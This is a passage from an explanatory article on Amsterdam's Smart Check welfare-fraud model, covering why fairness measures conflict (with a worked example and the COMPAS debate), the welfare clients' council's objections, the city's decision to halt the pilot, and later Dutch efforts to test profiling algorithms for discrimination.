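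As in hiring, the remedy is a random sample, which here means investigating some people who show no signs of fraud. The 14 data professionals whom Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector saw several obstacles. Inspectors find it pointless to check people who are almost certainly following the rules, and the sample has to be very large when violations are rare. The city's advisory council of welfare clients put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. At that rate, 1,000 random investigations would find about 30 cases of fraud and put about 970 other people under suspicion to improve the data. Until 2007 Amsterdam visited every applicant at home, which would have produced much more complete data but was far more intrusive than Smart Check.

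### Why the fairness measures conflict

Suppose the city knows who the real cases are, and that in both groups its model catches 60% of them and flags 10% of other people. The only difference is that group B has more real cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real cases | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Real cases flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Other people flagged | 90 of 900 | 80 of 800 |
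| Precision | 60/150 = 40% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False positive share | 9% | 8% |

The error rates are equal, but 60% of the flags in group A are wrong, compared with 40% in group B. In general,

precision = (r × t) ÷ [r × t + (1 − r) × f]

where r is the group's true rate, t is the share of real cases that the model catches and f is the false positive rate. If t and f are the same in both groups and r is not, precision has to differ, unless the model never flags anybody wrongly or never catches a real case.

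The city could raise precision in group A to 60% by wrongly flagging 40 people there instead of 90. The false positive rate in group A would then be 4.4%, so honest people in group B would be flagged at more than twice the rate of honest people in group A.

Researchers worked out this conflict in response to the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica examined in 2016. ProPublica showed that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black people high-risk more often than white people. The program's developer replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, and separately Chouldechova, then proved that a score can't generally meet both standards when the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. Both sides had described a real property of the program, and nobody could determine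 by mathematics alone which property mattered more.

Amsterdam also had to choose a measure of fairness. It rejected precision because it thought precision measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups. That is reasonable for an agency worried about needless investigations, but Dutch applicants could object that flags on them were more likely to be wrong.

A bad model can often improve on several measures of bias at once, although the proofs rule out perfect equality on all of them. If the model in the example had wrongly flagged 30% of the honest people in group A, cutting this to 10% would reduce the gap in false positive rates from 20 percentage points to zero, the gap in precision from 42 points to 20 and the gap in selection rates from 13 points to 5. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which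 reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

### Whether to use a model at all

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare clients and representatives of interest groups, had opposed Smart Check before the pilot. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate when so few applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of year of birth as a risk factor. In response, the city removed age and some other inputs but continued the project.

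The council's proportionality argument would apply even to an unbiased model. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the reporters that possible discrimination was one reason the council hadn't wanted the pilot, and that the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, however, all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have accepted it because its members feared another scandal. They had some reason to fear one, because in the Dutch childcare benefits affair the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, many of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

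Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to reweighting itself because a correction for migrants as a whole might leave a bias against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further split would make the bias harder to detect. In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended abandoning the model. He thought the city would do better to look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it.

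De Koning's team wanted about another year to test and improve the model, but could not "definitely" say that it wasn't discriminating. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because, he said afterwards, an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

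When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, the selection of applications went back to caseworkers, whose choices were also biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said this felt "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. The comparison is reasonable, but even if a model is as fair as the caseworkers, there is little reason to use it if it performs no better and flags more people.

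Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that the council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, when officials had already been working on the model for years. She also worried that the city's many protocols obscured political questions on which it had not yet set a policy, such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified.

### After the pilot

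By March 2025 Bodaar had ruled out using AI again to evaluate welfare applicants. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as "out of use" in an entry last changed in September 2025. The city had also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by the time the reporters published their investigation.

Weerts reports that in January 2026 more than 30 organisations were developing a Dutch national technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for discrimination. Some of the professionals Weerts interviewed want to test the whole decision process, including what caseworkers do with a model's output. Their reasons resemble Berkers's and Chen's: a 2024 study of checks on Dutch student grants had found that staff selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students.

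*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency, notes that there have been comparatively few outside evaluations of working government systems. It uses five years of real decisions to track disparities through each stage of recruitment and over time, compared with Amsterdam's few months of live data.
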